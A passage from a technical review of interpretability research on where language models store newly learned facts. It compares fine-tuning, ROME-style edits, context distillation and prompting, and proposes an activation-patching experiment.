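When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new facts, it recalled them perfectly whichever group of layers was trained, but each group supported mainly one kind of inference. Ordinary training changes both groups, so in effect it stores more than one usable copy. The result qualifies Hase and colleagues' finding that the success of an edit hardly depends on where tracing finds the fact, because the choice of layers mattered for inference even though it didn't matter for recall. Distillation through an adapter on every layer could also store several copies, but this is a guess from the architecture, since Feng and colleagues used only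 ordinary fine-tuning.

Training every layer doesn't guarantee that copies of a fact end up in the layers where they are needed. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on biomedical and academic facts. Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4% of the questions that chained two of them. The researchers then copied the subject's vector from one layer to another within the same model, without adding any information. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to 50.4%, versus 19.4% with a vector from an unrelated fact. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 39.0%.

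The 50.4% is an upper bound, because finding the best layers requires knowing the right answers. Still, it suggests the model had the facts in a usable form but in the wrong layers. The best source layers were either early or late, and the best destinations were in the middle. Dai and colleagues turned this into a training method that pulls the subject's vector in a middle layer towards its vector in a later one. The training nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions for two Qwen models and raised it by about 20% for two Llama models. They call the method self-distillation, but the teacher is a deeper layer rather than a model with the fact in its prompt.

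*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out its reasoning when it had learned them from separate training documents. It sometimes could when both facts were in the prompt, or when they had appeared together in training. The suggested reason is that attention can access both facts in the prompt at once, so the model doesn't have to retrieve either from its MLPs in the right order. This is the clearest indication here that models use in-context and trained facts through different mechanisms, though it is based on accuracy rather than measurements inside the model.

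### Two places where a trained fact can surface

A ROME edit acts at the subject's last token, but a model can also retrieve fine-tuned facts at later tokens in the sentence. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma, Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-2 XL on invented facts about films and actors. They then ran each model with its fine-tuned weights at some tokens and its original weights at the others.

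Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly restored the fully fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else left accuracy near zero. In some cases one of the two places was enough. The model could add the information while processing the name, or look it up just before answering, even though the name's vector then came entirely from the original weights. Gemma and Llama 3 relied on the late lookup much more than the two older models. In Gemma and Llama 3, this lookup depended mainly on attention's output matrices and on MLPs in the last layers.

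Nief and colleagues got similar results whether the new facts concerned invented actors or contradicted what the model had learned about real films. If distilled facts behave like these fine-tuned ones, the model can retrieve them by a route that a single ROME edit in a middle layer was not designed to create. But the experiments tested only direct recall, so they don't show which route the model would use to make inferences from the new facts.

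### Consequences that change without an inference

An edit can also correct a related fact without the model deriving one from the other. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, studied this with ROME and MEMIT on LLaMA2-7B and GPT-2 XL. For an edited fact $x$ and a related fact $y$, each with a question $q$ and an answer $a$, they computed

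$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big).$$

Each gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights to make an answer more probable. The similarity is high if the same change would help both answers. A first-order approximation shows why this should matter. For a small weight change $\Delta$,

$$P_{\theta+\Delta}(a_y\mid q_y)-P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\approx \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\cdot\Delta.$$

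If $\Delta$ points along the gradient for $x$, the answer to $y$ becomes more likely whenever the gradients for $x$ and $y$ are similar. ROME's change isn't a gradient step, so the approximation only roughly describes an edit's effects.

On RippleEdits questions about popular entities, gradient similarity correlated with the gain in the right answer's log-probability at 0.80 for ROME on LLaMA2, 0.77 for MEMIT on LLaMA2, and 0.63 for ROME on GPT-2 XL. For recently added facts, the correlation was 0.50. The points fall into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of the correlation may only reflect the difference between edits that worked and edits that didn't. They also note that they have not shown that similar gradients cause the ripple effect.

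After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also wrongly completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit made both more likely. The paper's abstract associates such failures with low similarity, which doesn't fit this case. When the question was what language DiCaprio speaks, the edit's gradient was more similar to that of "Syria" than to that of the correct answer, "Arabic". In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, gradient similarity between the two languages was near zero, and edits in one seldom carried over to the other.

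This kind of ripple can't occur with an in-context fact, because the weights don't change. A prompted model that answers "Arabic" must work that out from the prompt and what it already knows, whereas an edited model may give the same answer because the two facts happen to share weights. Distillation could produce the answer either way. Gradient similarity would take little compute to measure in a distilled model. If it predicted the distilled model's success as well as it does for edits, but had no relation to which questions the prompted model got right, then the distilled and prompted models would be reaching their answers differently, even if their ripple scores were equal.

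### How deeply the model holds the fact

Probes offer another way to test whether a model represents an implanted fact as it represents facts it treats as true. Slocum and colleagues tested prompts, document training and, as an example of locate-and-edit methods, AlphaEdit, but not ROME or context distillation. On Llama 3.3 70B, AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly every test. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without making the model's other answers consistent with it. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because another model had to break each detailed story into single-sentence edits.

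Slocum and colleagues' basic probe was a linear classifier trained on layer 35 to separate true from false answers to general-knowledge questions. When they applied it to the implanted facts, it mostly classified all but the most absurd falsehoods as true, and the facts they had replaced as false, whether the falsehoods came from a prompt or from document training.

The difference appeared in a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The experimenters implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They then trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics at a time to classify the remaining one. Because the probes' training data labelled the implanted false facts as false, the probes could use any direction that set those facts apart. They identified most of the implanted false facts with every implantation method. But among those implanted by training on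 documents, they missed all the ones about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model disbelieves a fact. Slocum and colleagues found that one of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how ordinary a text is. The synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than normal web text, and the probe may have picked up on that. A failed probe also doesn't show that the model retrieves the fact as it retrieves others, because a probe measures only one property of a vector, and very different computations can produce vectors that it classifies as true.

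One behavioural test is whether a new fact survives reasoning. Slocum and colleagues used documents to train false facts into Qwen3-32B, and the facts mostly survived up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, even though the model was instructed to question its knowledge. Gao and colleagues distilled false facts into the same model, and when they trained only on final answers, reasoning often brought the old belief back. The two studies used different facts and tests, so the contrast may reflect the training text more than distillation. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the document results carry over to distilled facts.

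Model size may also matter. *what happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar experiment that used probes to track related beliefs. Training on documents moved those beliefs in the expected direction in a model with 3 billion parameters, but also moved unrelated ones. The unrelated beliefs were more stable in a model with 8 billion parameters, but the new fact didn't always spread far.

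### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies gives one model the same facts in all three ways and compares the model's internals, though the tools to do so exist. An experimenter could choose a few dozen plausible new facts and, for each, prepare three versions of the model: the original with the fact in its prompt, a distilled copy and a ROME-edited copy. Each distilled or edited copy should hold only one fact, because ROME edits interfere with one another.

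All three versions would need to answer the direct question and draw at least some inferences correctly, since otherwise an internal difference between them might only reflect a failed edit. Keeping only the facts that meet this requirement would favour the edits that propagate best, so experimenters should report how many facts they excluded. The distilled copy must not have trained on the inferences used in the test, so experimenters would have to remove any that appear in the transfer set.

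The main measurement would be activation patching. Run version $A$ on a question, save its vector $h_A^{(l)}$ at the subject's last token after layer $l$, and put it in the same place in a run of the original model $B$ without the fact. The effect is

$$T_A(l)=P_B\big[o^*\mid h^{(l)}\leftarrow h_A^{(l)}\big]-P_B[o^*],$$

where $o^*$ is the new answer. For the ROME copy, $T_A(l)$ must be zero below the edited layer, because nothing has changed there yet. From the edited layer up it should jump to nearly the edit's full effect, at least until later tokens have finished reading from the subject. For the prompted model, the curve depends on whether attention brings the news to the subject's token or carries it straight to the end of the question. Nobody knows what it looks like for a distilled fact. A jump in one layer would resemble an edit, while a gradual rise would suggest that many layers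 contribute.

Repeating the measurement at the last token of the question would detect facts that the model retrieves just before it answers. Swapping vectors between the prompted and distilled versions would then test whether the vectors are interchangeable. If they are interchangeable from some layer onward, both on direct questions and on inferences that the student was not trained on, the model retrieves in-context and distilled facts the same way from that layer. If a distilled vector works only in the distilled version, the later layers must have changed too.

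Several things could confound the comparison. The news item moves every later token to a new position, so the runs without it should start with an unrelated passage of the same length. In the prompted run, later tokens can still attend to the news directly, so the experimenter would have to block that attention to see what the patched vector carries alone. Patching also overwrites what earlier layers added to the residual stream, as Nief and colleagues point out, so it can't easily distinguish a component that retrieves a fact from one that passes it on. Swapping weights at individual tokens would help with this for the distilled and edited copies, but not for the prompt. The experiment also needs a reverse patch, in which putting the original model's vector into the distilled copy should remove the new answer, because Makelov and colleagues found that interventions can activate paths the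 model doesn't normally use.

The comparison also needs a baseline for how much two models differ when given the fact by the same method. Two students distilled on the same fact with different random seeds would provide one. A third copy, fine-tuned on the teacher's answers without its probabilities, would show whether any difference from ROME comes from distillation itself or from training on varied text.
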